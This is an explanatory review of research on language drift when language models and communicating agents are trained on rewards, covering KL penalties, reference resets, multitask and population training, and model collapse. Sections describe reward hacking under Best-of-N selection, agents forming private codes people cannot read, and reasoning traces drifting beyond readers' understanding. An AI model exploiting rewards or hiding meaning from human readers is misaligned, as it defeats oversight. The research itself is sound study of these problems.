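SIL had no such collapse, but its agent gave a lower probability to the captions that people had written, while the agent's own messages became more probable under a separate language model. Together, these results suggest that the agent's language had narrowed towards common phrasing. SIL trains a model on model-generated text, and this narrowing resembles the early stage of model collapse, although the researchers did not directly measure the loss of rare words or phrases.

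Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning (SSIL) combines SIL and S2P. The teacher trains on the S2P loss, so it learns from both the reward and the human translations, and the student then imitates the teacher as before. SSIL reached a similar German score to the other methods and the highest English score, with no late collapse. It also predicted human captions better than SIL did, though not as well as S2P. Mixing the human translations into the student's data instead was unstable and never did as well as SSIL, so in this game it mattered where in the loop the human data entered as well as how much there was. Lu and colleagues suggest that learning from two different sources at once disrupts the imitation step.

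### From the translation game to language models

Each agent in these experiments had a single layer of 256 recurrent units and had learned English only from translated talks, so it had far less knowledge of English than a modern language model. Work on controlling drift has since moved to the fine-tuning of large models. Lambert explains that the most common safeguard in learning from human feedback is a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

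This penalty is closely related to the fluency term. If P is the agent's distribution over messages and Q is a reference model, then

KL(P‖Q) = −H(P) − average of log Q(message)

Lowering the last part makes messages more probable under Q, as the fluency term does, while the entropy part rewards varied output. Lu and colleagues tried the full penalty in the translation game, and it did worse than plain training on both German and English. They attribute this to the entropy part. But their Q was a caption model that did not take the French sentence as input. The frozen copy of the model that usually serves as Q does take the input, and it gives a low probability to a fluent answer on the wrong subject, so it can preserve some of the meaning as well as the grammar.

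In 2023, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues presented Elastic Reset, a training method that keeps a moving average of the model's recent parameters. At regular intervals, it resets the model to this average, then resets the average to the original pretrained model. The model loses some of its latest changes, including some of its drift, but recovers its reward quickly because the average has kept part of what it learned. The researchers tested the method on the translation game, on writing film reviews with positive sentiment, and on a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They report higher reward with less drift for the same number of training steps.

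*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares ways to stop language models from losing abilities such as translation and reading comprehension while they learn from human feedback. A simpler method, averaging the model's parameters from before and after this training, balanced reward and retained abilities better than nearly all the alternatives, which included a moving-average method by Noukhovitch and colleagues. The methods tested reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, whereas the constraints in the translation game improved both retention and reward.

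An imitation step can also restore an ability that a model has already lost. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model's score for extracting answers from texts in Indian languages fell from 50.44 to 17.67 after a further round of reward training. Training it to match its own earlier version raised the score to 47.13. The teacher here is an older model that still has the ability, whereas SIL's student imitates a newer teacher to gain task skill.

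A fixed reference becomes a problem when the model is supposed to change a great deal. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, therefore leaves out the KL penalty. Other researchers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes doing this when a long run became unstable and its score on programming problems dropped sharply. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such resets worked better than a constant penalty or one that weakened over time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, if each stage of training is accurate enough, resets let a policy reach the best possible reward without losing the range of good answers it started with. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model as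 the reference instead of resetting it suddenly.

Elastic Reset moves the model back towards its starting point, whereas these methods move the reference forward to the model. A reference reset limits how much the model can change in one stage, but not how far it can go over many stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, therefore warns that refreshing the reference makes it less effective at preserving the original model's abilities, and recommends a stronger penalty or stopping earlier instead. A moving reference suits a proposer better than a fixed one, because a proposer has to move away from its first problems, but it would also let slow drift accumulate.

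### Drift when only the answer counts

Work on larger models has also used the structure of the translation game. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a language model translate a sentence into another language and back, and rewards it according to how closely the result matches the original. As in the game, the intermediate translation affects the reward only through the back-translation. *Mending the Holes* (2026) scores the translation itself, using a check on its language, an estimate of its quality and a measure of how well its words match the source. This resembles the three-part reward of Lee and colleagues, with word matching in place of images.

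A more common case is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Training often rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning, like A's English, is not scored directly. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output. They prove that rewarding correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, while supervised training on a fixed dataset does.

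Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. A model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on the single likeliest answer, while human text always leaves some probability for others. Its divergence from human text therefore grows without limit as it approaches certainty, even if its reasoning remains readable. They acknowledge that drift, as they define it, can come entirely from the answers. The theorem is compatible with the translation game, where the agents were far from the best possible score and limits on their English raised their score.

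Sullivan and Koller test readability more directly. They trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems, once by supervised learning and once by reinforcement learning. Other language models then read parts of the trained models' reasoning, without seeing the problem, and guessed which answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning, even when the two versions solved about the same share of problems. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 41% of the problems, compared with 6% for Llama and 2% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour instead of drawing on what it can already do.

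The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning also had more trouble reading the reasoning of other runs of the same model than those trained by supervised learning did. Each run had drifted in its own direction. The study covers one dataset and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but its conclusion matters for self-play, which is designed to keep a solver working on problems it can't yet solve reliably.

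Rewarding answers does not always have this effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model learned from examples to reason in Greek and was then trained with a reward that had no term for language. At the end, 98.22% of its reasoning was in Greek, slightly more than at the start. This is a weaker test than Sullivan and Koller's because the reward training was short, at 16,000 completions, and reasoning can be in Greek without being easy to follow.

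## The picture-description game with human listeners

Comparing a message with a reference translation shows how far its wording has moved, but not whether a person would still understand it. Lazaridou and colleagues tested understanding by having people take the listener's place in a picture-description game. Reward training usually helped speakers more with their training partner than with people. This happened in one experiment even though the speaker could only choose among correct English sentences written by humans.

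### The game and its speakers

The game uses Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 clip-art pictures with several human captions each, many of them about two children called Mike and Jenny. The speaker describes a target picture so that the listener can tell it apart from another picture, the distractor. Both agents score 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 otherwise. The results below come from 1,000 difficult pairs of similar pictures.

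People first played both roles using only the existing captions. Listeners were right 81% of the time when the speaker chose a caption without seeing the distractor, and 97% when the speaker saw both pictures. An accurate description is therefore often enough, but in the remaining cases the speaker has to mention a detail that distinguishes the two pictures.

The study compared five types of speaker:

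- The from-scratch speaker has 100 symbols without meanings and learns only from the reward.
- The captioner imitates human captions and never trains on the reward. It sees only the target.
- The fine-tuned speaker starts as the captioner and then trains on the reward, with or without a KL penalty. It also sees only the target, so the distractor affects it only through the reward.
- The multi-task speaker trains on captions and the reward at the same time, as in supervised self-play.
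- The reranker leaves the captioner frozen. The captioner writes 20 candidate sentences, and a small trainable model that sees both pictures chooses one.

Each speaker's training partner learned alongside it. The researchers also tested the speakers with a fixed listener and with people. The fixed listener had already learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the two pictures. The people made 400 choices for each speaker.

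### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three types of language drift. One of these, structural drift, is a loss of grammar and fluency. They measure it by log p(m), the log-probability of the message m under a language model that does not see the picture. In an extreme example, the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty produced "it is camping camping" and repeated the last word many more times.

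In semantic drift, words lose their usual meaning. The researchers measure it with log p(m | i), the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that sees the target picture i, and also count how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with the human captions. One speaker, a reranker, produced "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. The sentence came from the frozen captioner, which sometimes makes mistakes, and a reranker can give a word a new use by repeatedly choosing the same mistake.

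Pragmatic drift occurs when the partner reads into a correct sentence something that a human would not. Measuring it directly would require knowing how both the partner and a person interpret each message, so the researchers use the difference

success with the training partner − success with people

A positive difference suggests pragmatic drift only if the messages are still grammatical and accurate, because people also fail to understand gibberish. The study's example of pragmatic drift is "Mike has a hat", said about two pictures that both show Mike with a hat.

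Sullivan and Koller describe a similar possibility in reasoning models. They argue that if a model's written reasoning would lead a reader to the wrong answer but the model gives the right one, the text no longer means the same thing to the model as it does to the reader. This argument assumes that the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer.

### Scores with partners and with people

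The table shows the share of difficult pairs in which each listener chose the target.

| Speaker | Training partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captioner (most probable words) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task (weight of 0.1 on captions) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
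| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A speaker's success with its partner poorly predicted its success with people. The speaker trained from scratch did best with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant.

The KL penalty corrected most of the structural drift. The average log p(m) was −442 for the fine-tuned speaker without the penalty, −11.75 with it and −8.63 for the captioner. But success with people rose only from 0.62 to 0.69, still 0.09 below the captioner, which had never trained on the reward. The sampling error on that difference is only about 0.03. A typical message from the penalised speaker was "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about the picture.

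This result is partly due to the fine-tuned speaker's design. The speaker could not see the distractor, so it could not pick out the detail that mattered in a particular pair. The captioner's 0.78 was also already close to the 0.81 that people achieved with human captions chosen without seeing the distractor. Fine-tuning therefore had little room to improve the speaker, but this does not explain why it made the speaker worse.

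### What a KL penalty protects

Lazaridou and colleagues credit the penalty to Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, who had added prior information about natural language to a referential game. A later analysis by Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, helps explain its limits. They show that maximising reward alone makes a language model's distribution collapse. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is instead

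π*(m) ∝ π_ref(m) × exp(r(m) / β)

where r(m) is the reward for message m. In Bayesian terms, the frozen model π_ref supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

Suppose the frozen captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 3% and "Mike is by the slide" a probability of 1%. Both are true of the target, but Mike also has a hat in the distractor, so a person needs to hear about the slide. If the training partner has learned to choose the target after either sentence, both earn the same reward, and the best policy uses the ambiguous sentence three times as often as the useful one. The penalty favours sentences that are probable under the captioner, regardless of how the listener interprets them.

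The penalty also did little to preserve meaning in a later version of the French-English-German translation game. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) repeated the game with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The scores are BLEU scores averaged over five runs.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
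| Reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Reward and KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Reward and human translations | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |

The penalty did not reduce performance in German but recovered only 1.2 of the 6.7 points lost in English. As in the earlier experiments with this game, the reference model did not see the French sentence. Elastic Reset, which periodically moves the model back towards its starting point, avoided the loss with almost no KL penalty.

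Seeded Iterated Learning did worse than training on the reward alone in both languages, although Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned it extensively and consulted its inventors. Its success in the original experiments may therefore depend on the type of network or the settings.

### True captions with private meanings

Pragmatic drift might have been a side effect of poor grammar or inaccurate descriptions. To rule this out, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's sentences with human captions of the target picture, up to five per picture. The speaker could only choose among them, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers then used the reward to train more and more of the two agents. In the table, a vision network is the part of an agent that turns a picture into numbers.

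| Parts trained on the reward | Partner | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's vision network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

When the vision networks were frozen, people understood the speaker better than its own partner did. When both were trained, the partner did better than people by 0.08. Two-thirds of this reversal came from the partner improving and one-third from people understanding the speaker less well. The decline was modest, and people still did much better than with the untouched captioner. But the partner's score rose at each step while the human score fell, so someone watching only the training score would have concluded that the speaker was getting better at communicating.

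"Mike has a hat" shows how this can happen. The sentence was true of both pictures, so the human listener had to guess, but the partner chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had developed an additional meaning for the sentence, perhaps that Mike had a yellow hat or that the target was the darker picture. The researchers do not know which convention the agents used.

The speaker could still use such a code if restricted to true captions. The listener needs only one bit of information to choose between two pictures, and a choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. For instance, the speaker could mention a hat whenever the target is the darker picture and something else whenever it is the lighter one. Each caption would be true, but the listener could ignore its meaning.

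A gate that checks a proposer's problems one at a time has the same limitation. It can reject invalid problems, but it does not control which valid ones the proposer chooses or what the solver learns from the pattern of choices. Lazaridou and colleagues note that agents also co-adapt in games that don't involve language.

### Training against a fixed listener

To prevent such private conventions, the researchers retrained four of their speakers on rewards from the fixed listener, much as Facebook's negotiation agent had trained against a frozen partner.

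| Speaker | People, after training with a learning partner | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Multi-task | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Three of the four speakers did better with people, although the noisy-channel reranker hardly changed. The fine-tuned speaker still did not reach the captioner's 0.78. Training against the fixed listener also made that listener less useful as a test. Its score had matched human success with the multi-task speaker exactly, at 0.71, but overestimated human success by 0.12 after that speaker was trained against it. As in the negotiation game, the speaker had probably learned its frozen partner's weaknesses.

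In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found that this problem can be much worse. They trained speakers against a single frozen listener in a game with three pictures of coloured shapes. When the speaker could use any of about 51,000 tokens, it succeeded 94% of the time with that listener on new pictures but only 36% of the time with other listeners, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it produced appear in the real descriptions. With a vocabulary of 15 relevant tokens, it succeeded 80% of the time with other listeners.

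Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the listener's overconfidence. The listener had learned from ordinary descriptions such as "blue circle", but it also gave confident answers to nonsense, and the speaker learned to use nonsense that produced the right answers. To fix this, they averaged the predictions of up to 30 separately trained listeners. The predictions matched for ordinary descriptions but differed for strange ones, so strange messages earned less reward. As the group grew, the gap between familiar and new listeners closed. With 30 listeners, the share of relevant tokens rose to only 48%, so the speaker's language was still far from ordinary descriptions.

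A single frozen listener can work well if the speaker has already learned the language and the listener was trained on broad data. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) finetuned a pretrained captioner as the speaker, with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, as the listener. The finetuning used no human captions. People then used captions to find the target among ten similar pictures. They succeeded 47.6% of the time with the finetuned speaker's captions, 36.2% with the original captioner's, and 42.8% with captions written by people.

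The human captions came from web pages and were often vague out of context. For one picture, the original captioner reproduced the human caption, "digital art selected for the #", while the trained speaker wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Training lowered a standard score of similarity to the human captions from 87 to 55, but it made the captions more useful to people. If drift were measured by distance from the original text, this improvement would count as drift.

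More recent work uses a language model as the frozen listener. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to describe charts of measurements over time. The listener reads the description and picks the matching series of numbers out of four. When the wrong answers were shuffled or rearranged versions of the correct series, the listener picked the correct one 72.5% of the time without reading any description, so the researchers used real series with similar averages and ranges instead. The trained model outperformed a captioner 24 times its size, including in tests with two listeners not used in training, though all the listeners were models.

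Some conventions are not drift. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained a speaker model to shorten its descriptions when the same pictures came up repeatedly in a game (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, 2025). The listener used in training had learned from human captions and was not updated. With photographs, the speaker's messages to people became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. People could follow the abbreviations because they had seen the longer descriptions earlier in the same game. By contrast, the convention behind "Mike has a hat" formed during training, so a new listener had no way to learn it.

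### Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

The reranker limits drift by restricting what the reward can change. The noisy-channel version scores each candidate sentence s as

score(s) ∝ p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

The captioner supplies the last factor, which favours sentences that describe the target well. The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after hearing s. The reward trains only this estimate. For example, Jenny might wear a hat in both pictures, but a funny one only in the target. Then "jenny is wearing a funny hat" should score higher than "jenny is wearing a hat", even if the captioner assigns the shorter sentence a higher probability.

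This speaker reached 0.86 with people, the best result of any speaker that wrote its own sentences while training with a learning partner. Freezing the captioner did not by itself prevent a gap between the partner's success and people's. The product-of-experts reranker chose from the same 20 candidates but compared each sentence with a single combined representation of both pictures, and its partner's success rate was 0.11 higher than people's. Including the captioner's probability in this reranker's score made its messages more fluent but lowered its success with people from 0.81 to 0.78. When both rerankers chose among human captions, the product of experts did better with people, at 0.93 against 0.88, so neither design is better in general.

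Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that a reranker cannot choose a sentence that the frozen model doesn't produce. If 5% of the captioner's sentences would distinguish the two pictures, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. If only one sentence in a thousand would, the chance is about 2%. They expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the task. A frozen proposer has the same limitation, since self-play may need problems that the original model would almost never write.

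Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the simplest form of selection, which takes N outputs from a model and keeps the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest. They prove that this works well if good answers are common enough and N is well chosen, but that a large N leads to reward hacking. A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but also a bad one that the reward model overrates.

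Selection therefore depends on the quality of the judge. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) compares methods that guide a frozen captioner, as it writes, with an estimate of how a listener would respond. Earlier methods derived this estimate from the captioner itself. Tuning them to make captions as informative as possible, according to a separate test model, made the captions so unnatural that they misled people. With CLIP as an independent listener, the same tuning produced captions that people interpreted correctly 11% to 15% more often than those of the earlier methods.

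## A two-message signalling game in which drift can be calculated

The agents in the negotiation, translation and picture games are too complicated for anyone to predict from their starting parameters whether a word will keep its meaning. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) study a game small enough to make this prediction possible. They derive which starting parameters will lead two agents to reverse the meaning of their words, and prove that adding a second task can prevent the reversal. They then test this remedy in a strategy game with English instructions.

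### The game

An instructor sees either a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who cannot see the shape, reads the message and pushes either a red or a blue button. Both agents score 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier games, the wording does not directly affect the score.

Each agent has a single parameter. Let p be the probability that the instructor uses the words conventionally, sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Let q be the probability that the executor does what the message says. The pair succeeds when both agents follow the convention or both reverse it, so

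expected reward = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when p and q are both 1 or both 0. When both are 0, the instructor sends "push blue" for a triangle and the executor pushes red. Jacob and colleagues count this as semantic drift if the executor initially followed the literal instruction more than half the time (q above ½).

### When the meaning reverses

Training moves each parameter in the direction that raises the reward. Up to a constant that sets the speed,

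rate of change of p = q − ½

rate of change of q = p − ½

Each agent therefore moves towards the convention if its partner mostly follows it, and away from it otherwise. Adding the two equations shows that p + q − 1 grows at a rate proportional to its value, and subtracting them shows that the difference between p and q shrinks. If p + q starts above 1, both parameters reach 1 and the words keep their meaning. If it starts below 1, both reach 0. If it starts at exactly 1, both settle at ½ and the agents do no better than guessing.

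Suppose the executor starts at 0.7 and the instructor at 0.2, for a sum of 0.9. The solution for the executor is

q(t) = ½ + 0.25e^(−t) − 0.05e^t

until the parameters reach the end of the scale. The last term is small at first but eventually dominates.

| Time | Instructor (p) | Executor (q) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
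| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The instructor initially moves towards the convention, but the executor moves away from it faster. The reward rises throughout, even as the meaning of the messages reverses. With the same executor, an instructor that started at 0.4 would have learned the conventional meaning.

These equations agree with the solution in the paper's appendix. A misprint there swaps the two agents' previous values in the step-by-step updates, but the differential equations and the result are correct. Jacob and colleagues also show that stopping the parameters at 0 and 1, as probabilities require, does not change which meaning wins.

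Extending the equations to agents that learn at different speeds helps explain why a frozen partner limits drift. If the instructor learns at speed a and the executor at speed b, the meaning reverses when

√b (p − ½) + √a (q − ½) < 0

at the start. A slower executor gives its own starting habits more weight. In the example above, the conventional meaning survives if the executor learns at less than four-ninths of the instructor's speed. If the executor is frozen, b is 0 and any q above ½ is enough.

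### Two instructors with opposite tasks

The remedy in the paper leaves the executor free to learn but has it serve two instructors. The first has the original task. In the second instructor's task, the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. For the second instructor, following the convention now means p₂ = 0, because its triangles require the blue button. Again up to a constant,

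rate of change of p₁ = q − ½

rate of change of p₂ = ½ − q

rate of change of q = p₁ − p₂

If both instructors start at 0.2, their influences on the executor cancel, so it initially stays at 0.7. Because the executor mostly obeys the words, p₁ rises and p₂ falls. The difference between them then pushes q up, which strengthens both trends until all three agents follow the convention. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens from any shared starting value of p₁ and p₂, provided q starts above ½.

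The proof depends heavily on the instructors starting out identical. Since their tasks are opposite, one instructor follows the convention as often as the other breaks it. At a shared value of 0.2, for example, the first follows it 20% of the time and the second 80%. If both followed it only 20% of the time in their own tasks, p₁ would be 0.2 and p₂ would be 0.8, and their influences would add up instead of cancelling. By the same equations, the executor would then have to start above about 0.92 to keep the conventional meaning, so a second task does not in general protect an executor from instructors that all misuse the words.

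Assuming that the instructors start out identical is realistic when they are copies of one pretrained model. Giving each agent only one parameter is a stronger simplification, which means, for example, that an executor cannot learn to obey "push red" while ignoring "push blue". Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents to future theoretical work.

### A test in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues ran an experimental test in MiniRTS, a game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy an opponent's base. One agent, the instructor, chooses an order, such as "attack with dragon", from the 500 most common in a set of human games. A second agent, the executor, turns the order into actions for every unit. People wrote all the orders, so the grammar of the orders cannot drift, but the executor can still come to interpret them differently. Both agents first learned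 to imitate people from 76,045 pairs of orders and actions. They then trained with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw.

Further tasks change how effective each type of unit is against the others. In one variant, swordsmen and dragons exchange attack strengths, as do spearmen and cavalry. The multitask executor trained on the original rules and two variants, with a separate instructor for each set of rules. All three instructors started as copies of the same model.

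Jacob and colleagues measured drift directly by ordering the executors to build particular units and recording which units they built. For each unit named in an order, they calculated the probability that the executor built something else, then summed these probabilities. The total, which is the off-diagonal mass of a table of units named against units built, was 2.98 for the executor trained on the original rules alone and 1.98 for the multitask executor, about a third lower. A unit that the executor always gets wrong adds 1 to the total, so considerable mismatch remained. The paper gives no figure for the executor before reward training, so some of the mismatch may have come from imperfect imitation.

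Some words drifted more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen overall under the original rules, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen could win more often. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this encouraged the meaning of "swordman" to drift. Drift has a different cause in the signalling game, where the conventional and reversed codes earn the same reward. Multitask training could still help, because a misreading that wins games under one set of rules may lose them under another. A solver that answered problems from several proposers with different subjects might benefit in the same way.

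In a second test, the researchers paired each executor with instructors it had not trained with. One instructor had only imitated people, and the others had trained on variants new to the executor. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| New instructor | Executor trained on original rules | Same, three times as many games | Executor trained on three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
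| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison because the multitask executor played the standard number of games under each of three sets of rules. Most of its advantage over the first column disappears when the single-task executor gets the same total practice. The remaining lead is 1.5 to 4.2 points, and the smallest lead is about the size of the sampling error. The executor does depend on its instructions, since the multitask executor won only 33.2% of games on variant D with a random instructor.

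Longer training also widened the gap in win rate between familiar and unfamiliar partners. On the original rules, the single-task executor won 65.7% of games with its own instructor, 17 points more than with the instructor that imitated people. After three times as many training games, the gap was 28 points. For the multitask executor, the gap grew from 16 points to 23. Part of each gap comes from the trained instructor's better strategy rather than from drift. Multitask training appears to have slowed co-adaptation in this game but not stopped it.

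With their own instructors and the standard number of games per set of rules, multitask executors won more often than single-task ones in three of the four versions tested and slightly less often in the fourth.

### Many partners instead of many tasks

A related remedy is to keep one task but vary the partner. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) reasoned that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others. They trained a questioner to work out what an image showed by asking an answerer ten questions. Both agents first learned by imitating human dialogues, and the researchers gradually replaced this imitation with reward training. In two versions of the experiment, one agent had three possible partners, and the program picked one at random for each batch of images.

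The researchers asked 61 people to rank the dialogues from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for relevance, grammar and coherence. The single pair's average rank was between 3.57 and 3.77 on every measure. The versions with three partners averaged between 1.83 and 2.35, about the same as agents that had only imitated people. The three-partner versions also identified the image about as well as the single pair.

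This is a large improvement, but variety may not be the only cause. Total training time was the same in every version, so each of the three partners received only about a third as many updates and had less opportunity to drift. The signalling game suggests that having a partner that changes slowly can also help preserve a word's meaning. However, the agent that all three shared received the full number of updates and still kept its language, so fewer updates cannot be the whole explanation.

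Jacob and colleagues also cite *Seeded self-play for language learning* (Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that populations help, but its experiment measured how many examples a listener needed to learn a new artificial language after practising with a population of speakers. Practice with more than ten speakers reduced that number, while a listener that practised with only five overfitted to them. The researchers alternated reward training with imitation to limit drift, so the experiment does not show that a population can limit drift by itself.

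*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a signalling game. The agents invent their own signals and take turns as sender and receiver, but the sender never sees what the receiver does. Pairs always learned to coordinate perfectly, but sometimes an agent would have acted differently on its own signal than its partner did. Such pairs could not learn to coordinate reliably with a newcomer. Agents reliably developed shared meanings only in groups of at least three, where all of them interacted with one another. But even three agents could agree on a code that no human would understand.

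*Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021) argues that agents in a fixed population start out different but eventually adapt to one another until they share private conventions, as a pair does. Its method keeps copies of agents from earlier in training and trains new ones to communicate with all of them, and regularly to imitate human captions. In a picture game, the resulting speaker's captions scored 29.3 BLEU against human captions. A method with a fixed population scored 25.4, slightly below the 26.1 of a single pair trained by supervised self-play.

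When the researchers paired speakers and listeners from five separate training runs, agents from growing populations did almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own. Agents from fixed populations did clearly worse with some partners from other runs. The growing population also did best in games with people. But another method, which occasionally reset members of a group to their pretrained state, reached 28.4 BLEU. Much of the improvement in language may therefore be possible without a growing population, if the training method keeps returning agents to human language.

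Adding more agents of the same kind may achieve little. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 2 to 20 speakers, with as many listeners, to invent a language for describing objects. When all the agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did not produce more consistent or more systematic languages. When their speeds varied, larger populations did better on both measures. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes similarly mixed findings on population size.

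Even the varied populations did no better than the best of the smallest populations, which had two speakers and two listeners. In those, the speakers learned much faster than the listeners. The agents started without any human language, so the experiment measured how orderly their codes were rather than whether they kept an existing meaning. Still, the result fits the signalling game, where the speaker does most of the adapting when the listener learns slowly.

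## Language models trained on their own text

A model trained repeatedly on its own text changes even without a reward or a partner, because each generation learns from an imperfect sample of the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse and divide it into two stages. In the early stage, the model loses rare cases, the "tails" of the original distribution. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. The early stage is easy to miss because rare cases contribute little to an average score.

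### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, occurs because finite samples can miss rare cases, and it would disappear with unlimited data.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple to represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks may put its highest probability between the peaks, where there is little data, and more data would not fix this. Without other errors, it arises only in the first generation, because a bell curve can exactly represent the output of another bell curve.

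Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective or the biases of gradient descent. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model gives each event a probability equal to the event's share of the training data. An event with a true probability of 0.001 has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the event is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

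If the event does appear, it runs a similar risk in the next generation. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of such models always ends up producing only one event, and that the chance of ending on a particular event equals its original probability. The rare event therefore becomes the only event in one chain in a thousand and disappears from the rest. Its average probability across the chains stays at 0.001, so the average does not reveal the loss. Neural language models do more than count events, and they give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so a loss need not be permanent for them.

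A similar calculation works for a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore slightly too small on average. If each generation fits M samples from the last,

expected variance after n generations = (1 − 1/M)^n × original variance

With M = 100, the variance shrinks by an expected 1% per generation, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. With M = 10,000, about 99% is left after 100 generations.

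Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias, and the theorem in Shumailov and colleagues' article uses this corrected estimate. The expected variance then stays constant, but each chain's variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few chains with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance of most chains shrinks. With M = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

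### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which together were as long as the original dataset, and repeated the process for each later model. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

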